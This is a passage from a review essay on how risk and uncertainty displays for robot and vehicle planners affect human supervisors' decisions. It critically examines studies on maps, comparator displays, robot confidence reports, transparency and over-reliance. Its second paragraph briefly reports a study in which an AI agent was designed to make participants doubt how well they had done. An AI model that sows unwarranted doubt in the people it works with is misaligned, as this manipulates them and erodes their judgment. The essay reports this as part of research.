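A map shows the supervisor where the risks on a route are, which a single figure cannot. A risk map marks where the vehicle is likely to fail, and an uncertainty map marks where the data are poor. Suppose a chart gives a depth of 30 metres at two places, and the vehicle will cross both at a depth of 25 metres. If the chart's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre at the first place, the vehicle will almost certainly clear the seabed. If the standard deviation is 10 metres at the second, there is a 31% chance that the seabed is shallower than 25 metres. A supervisor who saw this on a map could move the route or send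 a boat to measure the depth at the second place.

*Perceiving uncertainty* (2026) describes a pilot study of uncertainty maps for underwater vehicles. In 108 trials, 18 participants drew paths over a contour map of uncertainty in seabed depth while avoiding marine dangers. The map came from field data and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values between measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. An AI agent with one of three faces also tried to make participants doubt how well they had done.

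The settings of the map affected how often people redrew their paths, and more complex surroundings made them less willing to take risks. Redrawing is hard to interpret because it could mean that the map confused someone or that it helped them notice a problem with their first path. The study links moderate variance, one of the map settings, to better performance, but the inverted U-curve it reports would put the most redrawing at moderate variance. The doubt from the AI agent makes it even harder to isolate the map's effect. These results are a reason to test map settings before using them, but they don't yet show which settings to choose.

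People may also trust a map less when it shows uncertainty. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 161 people rated their trust in maps on topics such as health and housing. Some maps had plain circles, and others had circles that grew fuzzier as the data became less certain. People trusted the fuzzy maps less, and their trust fell further as uncertainty rose. They trusted maps with mostly low uncertainty about as much as plain ones. The fuzziness affected people's view of the map's accuracy more than their view of its maker's honesty.

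Srivastava and colleagues measured trust rather than decisions, so a lower rating is not necessarily a bad result. People should have less confidence in a map based on poor data. But the finding does give companies that sell planners an incentive to hide uncertainty, because doing so could make their products look more trustworthy.

An uncertainty map shows only the kinds of uncertainty that its designer included. For example, a map that covers only uncertainty about depth will show little uncertainty where depth measurements are dense, even if a fishing boat has set its nets there.

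### Several plans side by side

Showing plans together lets the supervisor see what has to be given up for extra safety. This comparison works only if the plans use a common scale, and a scale that makes plans easy to compare can hide how dangerous they all are.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes a US Army Research Laboratory test of two displays for crews who direct robotic combat vehicles. One draws a vehicle's full route, whereas the existing display only connects the start to the destination. The other, the Comparator Display, plots each route's scores on criteria such as distance, exposure to signal jammers and exposure to possible roadside bombs. The participants were ten volunteers from the laboratory's civilian staff.

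In the first test, participants drew the route they expected the vehicle to take. The area between the drawn route and the real one averaged about 1 hectare with the new display and 6 hectares with the old one. However, the new display already showed the correct route, so participants only had to trace it. Perelman and colleagues accept that the remaining error reflects how accurately people drew.

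In the second, harder test, participants saw a map with one route and had to work out whether the planner had tried to shorten the journey, avoid jammers, avoid bombs or avoid all threats. Nine of the ten did better with the Comparator Display, and the average improvement was about 16%. However, everyone did the 44 trials first without the display and then the same 44 with it, so practice could explain some of the gain. The display also showed one route at a time, although its purpose is to compare several. The test therefore measured whether people understood the planner's priorities, not whether they would choose a better route.

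Participants found the display's scale confusing because it scored every route relative to the shortest one. Perelman and colleagues replaced it with a scale on which higher is better. The new formula divides each route's cost by the lowest cost on display, subtracts the result from 2, and then raises all the scores by the size of the lowest one. Applied to the risks of the three seabed routes, it gives these scores:

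| Routes on display | A (0.5%) | B (2%) | C (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Only A and B | 3 | 0 | – |

Removing route C lowers route B's score from 12 to 0, although B's risk is still 2%. The scores in the first row would be the same if the risks were 5%, 20% and 80%. A supervisor can use the scores to rank the routes but not to check any route against a 3% limit, so the display should show the original percentages as well.

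Supervisors also have to choose between breadth and detail. Phorcys, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, develops tools for launching and recovering drones from commercial ships. Its LADON planner searches shipping schedules for Pareto-optimal plans. *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning* (Fouse, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) compared two views of these plans. The "List View" gives more detail on each plan, and the "Model View" lines up the measures of many plans so people can scan them. Two groups of 11 people used both views in opposite orders and commented aloud as they worked.

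Participants in Fouse and colleagues' study rated the task easier with the List View (8.32 against 7.45 on a ten-point scale, p = 0.031). They felt more confident that they had assessed the plans accurately with the Model View (8.09 against 6.82, p = 0.076). Participants rated 13 statements, so there is about an even chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck. They generally preferred whichever view they used second, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than layout.

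The comments are more useful than the ratings. Participants wanted to pick out the best two or three plans, then compare them in depth, with help understanding how each measure should affect their choice. The researchers sensibly proposed combining the two views, but they did not measure whether either view helped people choose better plans.

In *NEREUS* (2025), Wu, Hwang and Bietz present a prototype that shows risk in several forms on one screen. They designed it for mission controllers who have to reroute astronauts on a moonwalk around an unexpected hazard when the terrain data are incomplete. It offers the shortest route, the safest route (the one with the highest estimated probability of returning to base) and a compromise between them. Each route has a risk bar, a trend line and a written summary of its dangers. On the map, colours mark the severity of hazards and hatching marks terrain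 with poor data. Labels such as "normal" and "dangerous" replace raw battery and medical readings. Controllers can also draw their own route and get a probability of return for it, which is valuable if they know something the model leaves out.

Wu and colleagues had people try the prototype in four 45-minute sessions over video call. Participants said the risk bars influenced their final decision most. They overlooked the oxygen and battery indicators, which were underneath other panels, and some had trouble telling the coloured routes apart. Missing the indicators is worrying because a shortage of oxygen and a steep crater wall need different responses, even if they produce the same risk bar. The team plans to keep the oxygen and battery readings permanently visible.

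Participants rated their trust in the system at 6.0 out of 7 and their frustration at 1.5, but the spread of the scores suggests that only two people gave ratings. The team had planned to test whether people made faster and more accurate decisions with the system than with existing checklists, but reported no such comparison. It also hasn't yet validated the model used to calculate the probability of return, so it is unclear whether high trust is a good result.

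### Preference and performance

Two larger studies measured performance as well as opinion. In *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017) asked 24 people, most of them students, to monitor recordings of two drones that looked for fires and intruders. Each person used a conventional screen for one mission and a virtual-reality headset for another, with or without predictions.

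The predictions came from neural networks trained to imitate an operator's judgements of which drone mattered most and how much danger it was in. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more important drone, and a cloud of smoke surrounded a drone whose risk score passed a threshold. The smoke, which seems an odd choice for a mission about finding fires, identifies the endangered drone but does not show how large the danger is or whether the cause is a wall, the other drone or something else.

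The researchers stopped each mission twice to ask 10 questions about matters such as the drones' positions, tasks and batteries. Participants later rated their workload.

| Display | Situation awareness (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) | Positive comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 14.91 | 853 | 0 | 7 |
| Screen with predictions | 14.33 | 915 | 0 | 7 |
| Virtual reality | 16.25 | 638 | 5 | 5 |
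| Virtual reality with predictions | 16.46 | 740 | 10 | 5 |

Virtual reality significantly improved situation awareness and reduced workload compared with the screens. The predictions had no significant effect on either. The version with smoke received the most positive comments, but most of those ten comments were about comfort or ease of understanding, and only one praised the predictions. With 12 people using each display, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also could not separate the effects of the smoke and the spotlight, and its questions about position and battery level did not directly test whether people noticed danger. Roldán and colleagues suspect that operators needed training to interpret the cues.

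*Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer comparison of what people like and how well they choose. In the experiment, 58 students each planned 48 routes for delivering emergency supplies through a road network, using six styles of map to show the chance that flooding would block a road. They earned 20 Australian cents for every route that flooding did not block.

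| Map style, from most to least preferred | Median planning time | Average risk that the route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blue shading | 15.4 s | 48.4% |
| Red shading | 16.6 s | 49.5% |
| Blue circles | 18.3 s | 49.4% |
| Blue stripes | 21.2 s | 46.5% |
| Red warning signs | 19.6 s | 47.3% |
| Red sketchy lines | 18.8 s | 47.7% |

People preferred the shaded maps and used them fastest, but chose riskier routes with them than with the less popular striped ones. Red did not make people more cautious than blue. Cheong and colleagues suggest that a map that is harder to read may lead people to think harder about the route. That is plausible, but the link between time and risk is based on six map styles, and the largest difference in average risk was only 3 percentage points.

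Red shading led to the riskiest routes on average, yet the fewest of them were blocked, 217 out of 464, compared with 238 for blue shading. These differences are small enough to be luck, and the researchers traced one apparent success for red shading to fewer than 20 dangerous routes that happened to get through. Supervisors who judge a display by how their last few missions turned out could easily credit it for similar luck.

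Compared with red shading, stripes lowered the average risk by three points and added just under five seconds to the median planning time. That delay could matter if a vehicle is already drifting towards a wall, but it hardly matters when a team is choosing a seabed route the evening before launch.

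## Whether risk estimates improve the supervisor's choices

A risk estimate improves a choice only if the supervisor would have chosen differently without it. Suppose a client pays $100,000 for each seabed survey, even if the $2 million vehicle is lost. On nine days in ten the risk of loss is 1%, and on the tenth, when the currents are strong, it is 20%. A team that can't tell the days apart faces an average risk of 2.9%. It does best to launch every day, and earns $42,000 a day on average after losses. A team with an accurate estimate stays in port on the bad days and averages $72,000. If the risk on the bad days were only 4%, both teams would do best to launch every day, and the estimate would not increase earnings.

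### Deciding whether to let the robot drive

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested a choice of this kind. They paid 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map was dark except near the robot and where it had already been. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the task at any time.

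Supervisors began each task with 5 points towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it and 0.1 for each move they made by hand, so steering for 30 moves, roughly the length of the grid, lost them as many points as aborting. Letting the robot drive all the way was therefore better than aborting whenever it had more than a 40% chance of success.

In some tasks the robot reported its confidence before it set off, in a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The software produced the report in four steps:

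1. It simulated the task 100 times. Each run scored +100 for reaching the goal or −100 for falling into a crater, minus 1 for every move.
2. It treated runs that scored zero or more as acceptable, and divided the contribution of the acceptable runs to the average score by the contribution of the others.
3. It converted this ratio to a confidence score between −1 and 1.
4. It turned the confidence score into one of five labels, with "fair" covering −0.25 to 0.25 and "very good" covering everything above 0.75.

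The paper prints the third step as:

> score = 2 / (1 + e^ratio) − 1

The software can't have used this formula. Runs that score below zero make a negative contribution, so the ratio is never positive and the confidence score never falls below 0. The robot could not report "bad" or "very bad" confidence, however often it crashed. The formula (G − L) / (G + L) does cover the whole scale, where G is the contribution of the acceptable runs and L is the size of the contribution of the others. The table compares the two formulas for a robot that scores 70 when it succeeds and −115 when it fails.

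| Chance of reaching the goal | Printed formula | Alternative formula |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00, "very good" | 0.84, "very good" |
| 80% | 0.84, "very good" | 0.42, "good" |
| 50% | 0.30, "good" | −0.24, "fair" |
| 20% | 0.08, "fair" | −0.74, "bad" |
| 0% | 0, "fair" | −1, "very bad" |

Participants who received genuine reports did see "bad" and "very bad", so the mistake is probably in the paper rather than the experiment. Even with the alternative formula, robots with a 2% and a 7% risk of failure would both report "very good" confidence in this example.

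The report also covers only part of what a supervisor might want to know. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the full framework behind it, which has five indicators: the expected outcome, the quality of the planner's solution, the quality of its model, its fit with what the user intended, and its past experience. The experiment used only the first. In the paper's example, a dispatcher must decide whether to send out a doughnut truck when a motorcycle gang is waiting to rob it. Simulations can account for the gang's usual behaviour, but perhaps not for unusual weather that disrupts the sensors tracking it.

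Conlon and colleagues compared genuine reports with no report at all, and also gave some participants labels that the software picked at random. People failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none (χ² = 19.8, p < 0.0001). The paper calls this a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22. For a comparison of two conditions, V is the square root of χ² divided by the number of observations:

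> V = √(19.813 / 904) = 0.15

A V of 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 moderate, so the effect was fairly small. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect, with a V of about 0.36. The 904 observations are tasks, and each participant completed about eight. The test treats them all as independent, so the p-value is less reliable than it looks. *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, a summary of the project, lists two papers on these same 155 people, so they count as one experiment.

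People aborted more missions when the robot gave a report, and so avoided some of the failures. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a failure is compared with an abort. Under the experiment's points system, aborting made little sense unless the robot was more likely to fail than succeed, but the owners of a $2 million vehicle might prefer a supervisor who aborts more often.

The reports clearly influenced who drove. People steered more when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more of the driving to it when it reported "good" or "very good". But they also tended to follow the random labels. They couldn't tell from a label alone whether it was reliable, and a few short tasks gave them little chance to find out.

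Self-reported trust was not significantly higher when the robot's reports were genuine (p = 0.06 for trust in its capability and 0.25 for trust in its reliability). It was about one standard deviation higher for robots that drove well than for robots that made random moves half the time. People seem to have judged the robot mainly by its driving, but they used its reports whether or not the reports were accurate.

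The apparent difficulty of a task also affects whether people delegate it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a statistical model to people's decisions about whether to send out a delivery robot. People with high trust always sent it on simple deliveries and sent it on 91% of complex ones. People with low trust sent it on 46% of complex deliveries. The robot succeeded equally often on both kinds of delivery, so its success rate did not justify the extra caution on complex ones. The comparison between high and low trust is less informative, because this type of model estimates trust partly from the same choices that trust is meant to explain.

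### Judging whether a route is safe

When risk is given as a percentage instead of a label, researchers can measure how much of the information people use. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, showed students 15-minute-old radar images of severe storms with an aircraft's planned route drawn across them. The students either judged whether a route would stay at least 20 nautical miles from dangerous weather for the next 45 minutes or chose the safer of two routes, then rated their confidence. Half of the routes were dangerous. Each student made 20 decisions in training and 40 in the test, and the analysis included 324 of the students.

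One group had only the radar. The other three also saw the probability that each route would come too close to the storm, at three levels of accuracy. Parmar and Thomas measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 70% for a route that does come too close scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

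| Tool | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score | Cut in error compared with no tool | Cut if students had copied the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 | – | – |
| About as accurate as forecasts at the time | 0.18 | 0.22 | 8% | 25% |
| More accurate | 0.09 | 0.18 | 26% | 63% |
| Far more accurate | 0.04 | 0.14 | 41% | 83% |

Without the tool, the students did barely better than someone who always says 50%. The tool's probabilities helped, but only very slightly when they were as accurate as real forecasts. In every group, the students would have done much better by repeating the tool's figure. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, so they had to learn from feedback, and their initial wariness was sensible. Parmar and Thomas suggest telling operators the expected accuracy, which seems an easy improvement for any planner with a track record.

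The students' trust ratings were a poor measure of the tool's quality. Their average rating was 4.02 with the least accurate version, 4.57 with the middle one and 4.58 with the most accurate. The group without a tool averaged 4.16. The most accurate version had less than half the error of the middle one, but a team choosing between the two by users' trust would have had no reason to prefer it.

The results are hard to apply to a cockpit because Parmar and Thomas generated each percentage from the known outcome of the route, without considering the storm itself. The tool was therefore no more likely to be wrong about a confusing storm than an obvious one. A real forecast will often fail on the same unusual storms that mislead the pilot, which makes it less useful as a second opinion.

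The percentages may also have been too close to 50%. According to the paper, the middle version showed an average of 70% for dangerous routes and 30% for safe ones. With half the routes dangerous, a calibrated tool with the same Brier score would have averaged 82% and 18%. Students who believed the figures would have been less certain than the evidence justified.

### Checking the advice

A supervisor can also check the planner's advice, but checking takes time, so it helps to know when it is worthwhile. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants had to pick the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with help from software that was sometimes wrong. They could check its advice with a calculator, but this cost them money.

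When a decision had higher financial stakes, participants checked more and were more likely to reject wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload, which seems an acceptable trade-off. These results suggest that risk estimates could help a supervisor who has twenty plans to approve and time to examine five. But the supervisor would need some other reason to check the plans with low risk estimates, because an error in the model can make a dangerous plan look safe.

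Loft and colleagues also compared two levels of *transparency*, meaning how much of its reasoning the software shows. With more transparency, participants checked the advice less often and high stakes no longer slowed them down, but their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count less checking as a benefit, which it is if the display already contains what the calculator would have revealed. But if the advice is wrong for a reason the display leaves out, a clear explanation may stop people from making a check that would have helped.

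Other experiments on transparency had somewhat more encouraging results for accuracy. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 of them from safety-critical fields, more than half military. In six, people responded to a machine's proposals, much as a supervisor responds to a planner's options. Three of these found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and another found no effect. None found that it increased workload. Two studies reported faster responses, one reported slower responses and one reported no change in speed.

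Transparency also tended to help people supervising a machine as it worked. But in one experiment, licensed nuclear operators who were given separate displays showing what the plant's automation was doing noticed fewer deviations in the plant itself and checked its state less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant, and that watching both at once may have been too demanding.

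We can't tell from the review which information a planner should show. All 17 experiments compared displays with less information to displays with more, but the added information ranged from battery levels to the machine's predictions and its uncertainty. Twelve experiments used people with no expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies also measured situation awareness in different ways. In one, people scored better on tests of what they knew but didn't rate their own awareness any higher.

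### How a suggestion changes the search

*Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's advice when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. In an older experiment with airline pilots, over-reliance was more complicated than approving whatever appeared on the screen.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots to reroute four flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and all could see the same maps of storms, winds and air routes. Ten sketched their own routes from point to point while the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and a suggested route was already on the screen when each case began.

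The table shows the number of pilots out of ten in each group, for the two most revealing flights.

| | Sketching only | Computer suggests on request | Computer suggests automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

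On the first flight, from Portland towards Chicago, every pilot went north of the storm. Most of those who sketched their own route went farther north than the computer's route. They had to choose each leg separately, and at one point the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Looking at that part of the map, they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots given a complete route by the computer mostly looked at it on the national map, decided it was clear of the weather and accepted it.

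Both routes were reasonable, so this was a difference in what the pilots thought about rather than over-reliance. It surprised the researchers, who had predicted in general terms that suggestions might make pilots neglect uncertainty but had not realised that it would happen on this flight. The same could happen with a risk-aware planner, because a supervisor who receives route B complete, with "2%" beside it, never has to decide how close to pass the rock wall.

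Suggestions helped on the second flight. A storm lay ahead, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of them had never looked at the winds. With the computer's help, nine pilots in one group and all ten in the other went north.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer gave poor advice because it treated the forecast as certain. It proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, in a region where summer storms can grow quickly. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route, four chose it, compared with one of the ten who only sketched routes. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the harm is less certain than the effect on the first flight.

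The pilots who accepted the eastern route had not simply trusted the computer. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out alternatives, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the eastern route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because a designer can't learn from it what to change.

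Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. The one pilot in that group who chose the eastern route did so by picking the leg that looked safest at each point, without comparing whole routes. Another flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

The fourth flight had to avoid a single storm near Dallas. Going north saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. The computer's suggestion made no clear difference to their choices. The pilots seem to have disagreed about how much fuel the extra safety margin was worth, and a stated risk limit would make that kind of disagreement explicit.

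Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route in each general direction, for example one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. This is similar to offering a supervisor several options. They add that people may then fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. A planner that accounted for forecast errors would probably not have recommended the eastern route, but it would still have given the pilots a finished route and therefore the same reason to skip the details.

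### Whether more context helps

One possible remedy is to show people the situation before they see the advice. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 people online to command a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to land a probe. Participants saw six charts of the planned descent, such as its speed, heating and acceleration. They made an initial decision, saw an AI adviser's recommendation and then made a final decision. Two-thirds of the treatment groups also saw conditions at Mars beforehand: the positions of the navigation satellites, any dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.

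People who saw the conditions made better decisions on their own. Before they heard the adviser's view, their choices matched the adviser's, which were always right, 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for people who hadn't seen the conditions. Those who hadn't seen them were much more likely to change their minds to match the adviser, and the researchers conclude that showing people the conditions reduces over-reliance.

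The first result is useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because with an adviser that never errs, changing your mind to match it is always correct. After hearing the advice, all the groups were right about 90% of the time. At the midpoints of the two ranges, people without context went from roughly 72% right to 90%, correcting nearly two-thirds of their mistakes, while people with context went from about 88% to 90%, correcting only about a fifth. By this rough calculation, context made people more independent of the adviser, even when they were wrong.

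That independence could be valuable when an adviser sometimes makes mistakes, since a person who has already reached a sound judgement has some basis for rejecting bad advice. Testing this would require an experiment that includes bad advice. Some participants in the study had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain before deciding, which made the task more frustrating and did not significantly improve their decisions. A supervisor with limited patience would probably do better to focus on conditions at the site than to grade the planner's charts.

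### What laboratory choices can measure

Researchers can score a choice as right or wrong only if they know everything that could go wrong in the task. Laboratory tasks are therefore good for measuring whether people understand a risk estimate, how much weight they give it and whether they notice that it is unreliable. The weather experiment measured how much of the tool's information went unused, which would be nearly impossible on real flights.

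Laboratory dangers are also far more common than those most supervisors face. Half the routes in the weather experiment were dangerous, whereas the seabed team is choosing between risks of 0.5% and 2%. An experiment would need about 2,300 missions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in losses from 2% to 1%. Frequent errors in the laboratory probably also keep people alert. If a planner gives bad advice once in a hundred decisions, a participant who makes twenty decisions has an 82% chance of never seeing any. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a conundrum in which supervisors of more reliable automation are less likely to notice when they need to intervene.

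In several of these experiments, the machine also had better information than the person about every relevant danger. The grid robot ran its simulations on the full layout, including craters that the participants couldn't see. The weather tool's percentages came from the outcome itself, and the Mars adviser was never wrong. People in these tasks could do well by following good advice, and had no information that the machine lacked. In Layton and colleagues' third flight, by contrast, an experienced pilot could know that summer storms in Texas grow unpredictably, while the computer's calculations assumed the forecast was correct. Pilots who had seen the route between those storms on the screen from the start were the most likely to choose it.

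## Whether the output helps people find hazards and plan mitigations

An experienced airline pilot knows things about summer storms that the calculations in the last section left out. A planner would be more useful if its output prompted people to apply such knowledge. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people an optimising planner's options and risk estimates, then scoring the hazards and mitigations they come up with. The closest study, from NASA's Ames Research Center, concerns drones that map wildfires.

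### A risk score for drone pilots

For *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones at a time. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with an automated assistant and two without. In one mission of each pair, a drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast. In the other, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones. Pilots could respond with three ready-made manoeuvres, called plays, which sent drones back to base, landed them at a chosen site or transferred one drone's route to another.

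The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100, coloured green below 50, yellow from 50 to 79 and red from 80. It sent a chat message whenever the score changed and gave the reasons if the pilot typed "why". When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the menu, ready to execute.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who responded to the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
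| Pilots who responded to the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to respond to the battery fault | 77.5 s | 43.0 s |
| Average time to respond to the weather | 66.8 s | 33.5 s |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Situation awareness rating, out of 46 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.55 |

Dulchinos and colleagues meant the study to be exploratory, and their abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance. But the battery result is hard to attribute to chance. Eight pilots responded only when they had the assistant, and none responded only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. The corresponding figure for the weather result is about 6%. About half the pilots had already seen both problems with the assistant before they flew without it, which should have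 made them easier to spot.

The response times are less reliable. They exclude pilots who never responded, so they probably understate the benefit. The averages without the assistant come from only two and five people. For the battery fault, the paper's table counts five assisted pilots, although its text describes all ten as responding.

Nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both missions, and the tenth acted before the recommendation arrived. Half executed their first play without previewing it. Fully handling the battery fault required a second play to reassign the drone's route. All the pilots did this with the assistant, and one did it without.

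The ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly. Workload was low throughout, which left little room for the assistant to reduce it. The situation awareness ratings are more surprising, because eight of the ten pilots had missed a failing battery when they flew alone. However, the pilots rated their own awareness, and they couldn't lower their ratings for a fault they hadn't noticed. Dulchinos and colleagues also suggest that the assistant might have opposite effects on awareness. Its alerts make pilots aware of a risk, but pilots who rely on it to monitor the batteries may pay less attention to them.

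The study is good evidence that an alert with a recommendation gets people to deal with a hazard the designers anticipated. It is much weaker evidence about risk estimates. The researchers scripted the scores in advance, so no planner calculated them, and pilots received the score together with the message, the explanation and the preselected play. A simple battery alarm might have worked just as well. Pilots also had only three plays to choose from, so they had little scope to devise their own mitigation.

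The assistant reported every hazard in the test. The test would have revealed more if it had included a third event that left the score green, such as a helicopter straying into the area. If pilots with the assistant had missed the helicopter more often than pilots without it, that would have meant the score was discouraging them from looking.

### Totals and breakdowns

A risk score might not have achieved much without the rest of the assistant, because a total probability combines the chances of several different failures and nobody can work out the parts from the total. For example, the two seabed routes both had a 2% risk, but one needed slack water as a precaution and the other needed a waiting ship. A high total may prompt a supervisor to look for the cause in a map, a replay of failed simulations or an answer to "why", but they may not look if the total is low.

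A planner that divides the risk limit among its constraints could show more than a total. The p-Sulu Planner of Ono and colleagues returns only a plan and a schedule, but a designer could also display the share of risk that it gives each obstacle. In the earlier example of a route past two obstacles, the best plan allowed a risk of 0.93% at the first and 0.07% at the second. Suppose the team can afford to halve the vehicle's position error near one of them, and keeps the same path:

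| Mitigation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Halve the error near the first obstacle | 0.07% |
| Halve the error near the second obstacle | 0.93% |

The breakdown shows the supervisor where to spend the money, which they could not have learned from the total.

The output doesn't show designers or supervisors how to reduce the position error. Suppose the 1-metre error near the first obstacle comes partly from the current (0.8 metres) and partly from navigation (0.6 metres), and the two are independent. Perfect navigation would cut the risk there from 0.93% to about 0.16%, and crossing in still water would cut it to about 0.004%. A designer could produce these figures by rerunning the simulation with each source of error removed, and a supervisor could act on them by delaying the launch until slack water.

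The shares are also easy to misread as a ranking of dangers. The first obstacle has the larger share because a wide margin there would force a long detour, so the planner accepted more risk. The second obstacle may be just as dangerous, but its share is small because the vehicle keeps more than three metres away from it. A supervisor who misread the shares might later approve a short cut too close to the second obstacle.

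Even a detailed breakdown of the risk omits any hazard missing from the model, such as the fishing net on route A. A 1978 experiment suggests that people are poor at spotting such gaps, so a supervisor who reads a list of "current, depth, battery" may not think of fishing. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with whole branches removed from some of the diagrams. People who saw the shortened versions should have assigned much more of the probability to "all other problems", but they assigned only a little more.

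### What people do with a list of hazards

NASA researchers have tested how people use a hazard-by-hazard display. In *Usability of Pre-Flight Planning Interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider Tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave 16 people the planned routes of four drones, with predicted problems such as low battery, nearby people and obstacles. Half the participants were human factors specialists at NASA and the other half had some experience of flying drones, according to a companion paper, *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools* (2023). Everyone used two displays, one that listed all the hazards for all the drones in a single table and one that required them to select each drone in turn.

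Participants identified the risks correctly in 119 of 128 answers. They did worst on low batteries, answering 26 of 32 correctly. People who counted the hazards correctly on both displays took an average of 14 seconds with the single table and 25 seconds with the other display. These results show that people could read the displays, but the researchers' questions often named the kind of hazard to look for. The study also had no group without a display, so it cannot show how many hazards people would have found by themselves.

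The participants' mitigations are more informative. In one scenario, a drone's route passed over people fishing by a creek. All eight people who saw this scenario on the second display noticed the problem and changed the route, and six of them moved the same waypoint north. But the drone was already short of battery power, and a longer route made this worse. Only two people indicated they had considered the battery. Other participants moved a route away from one hazard and found they had created another. Some needed many attempts to get an acceptable route.

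An optimiser is good at planning mitigations because it can account for every modelled hazard at once. The operator could sensibly point out the people by the creek and leave the planner to find a way round them that the battery allows. This still depends on the operator noticing anything the model leaves out. Feldman and colleagues suggest offering several acceptable routes, or a heat map of areas to avoid, to keep operators involved in finding a solution.

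### Having software criticise a person's plan

Several other methods aim at finding hazards or flaws more directly. Their developers have measured quite different things:

| Method | How it works | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Plan critique | Software checks a plan that a person has drawn up | Planning time and satisfaction |
| Human-robot red teaming | A person and chatbots question the planner's model | Whether a planner could then avoid known failures |
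| Incident search | Software compares a plan with past accidents | Relevance of the incidents and quality of the reports |
| Scenario analysis | A group works through one critical event | Weak points found and participants' opinions |
| Premortem | People imagine that the plan has failed and explain why | Mostly confidence, but also risks and changes to the plan |

In plan critique, the person draws up the plan and the software checks it, which reverses their usual roles. The person therefore has to think about each step, whereas airline pilots who received a finished route often skipped the details. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of this kind for fire chiefs. The software checks the chief's plan step by step, using a list of what each action requires and changes. It also works out *landmarks*, conditions that every successful plan has to satisfy at some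 point. If a large fire requires large engines and none are available, the software can warn the chief before they finish the plan.

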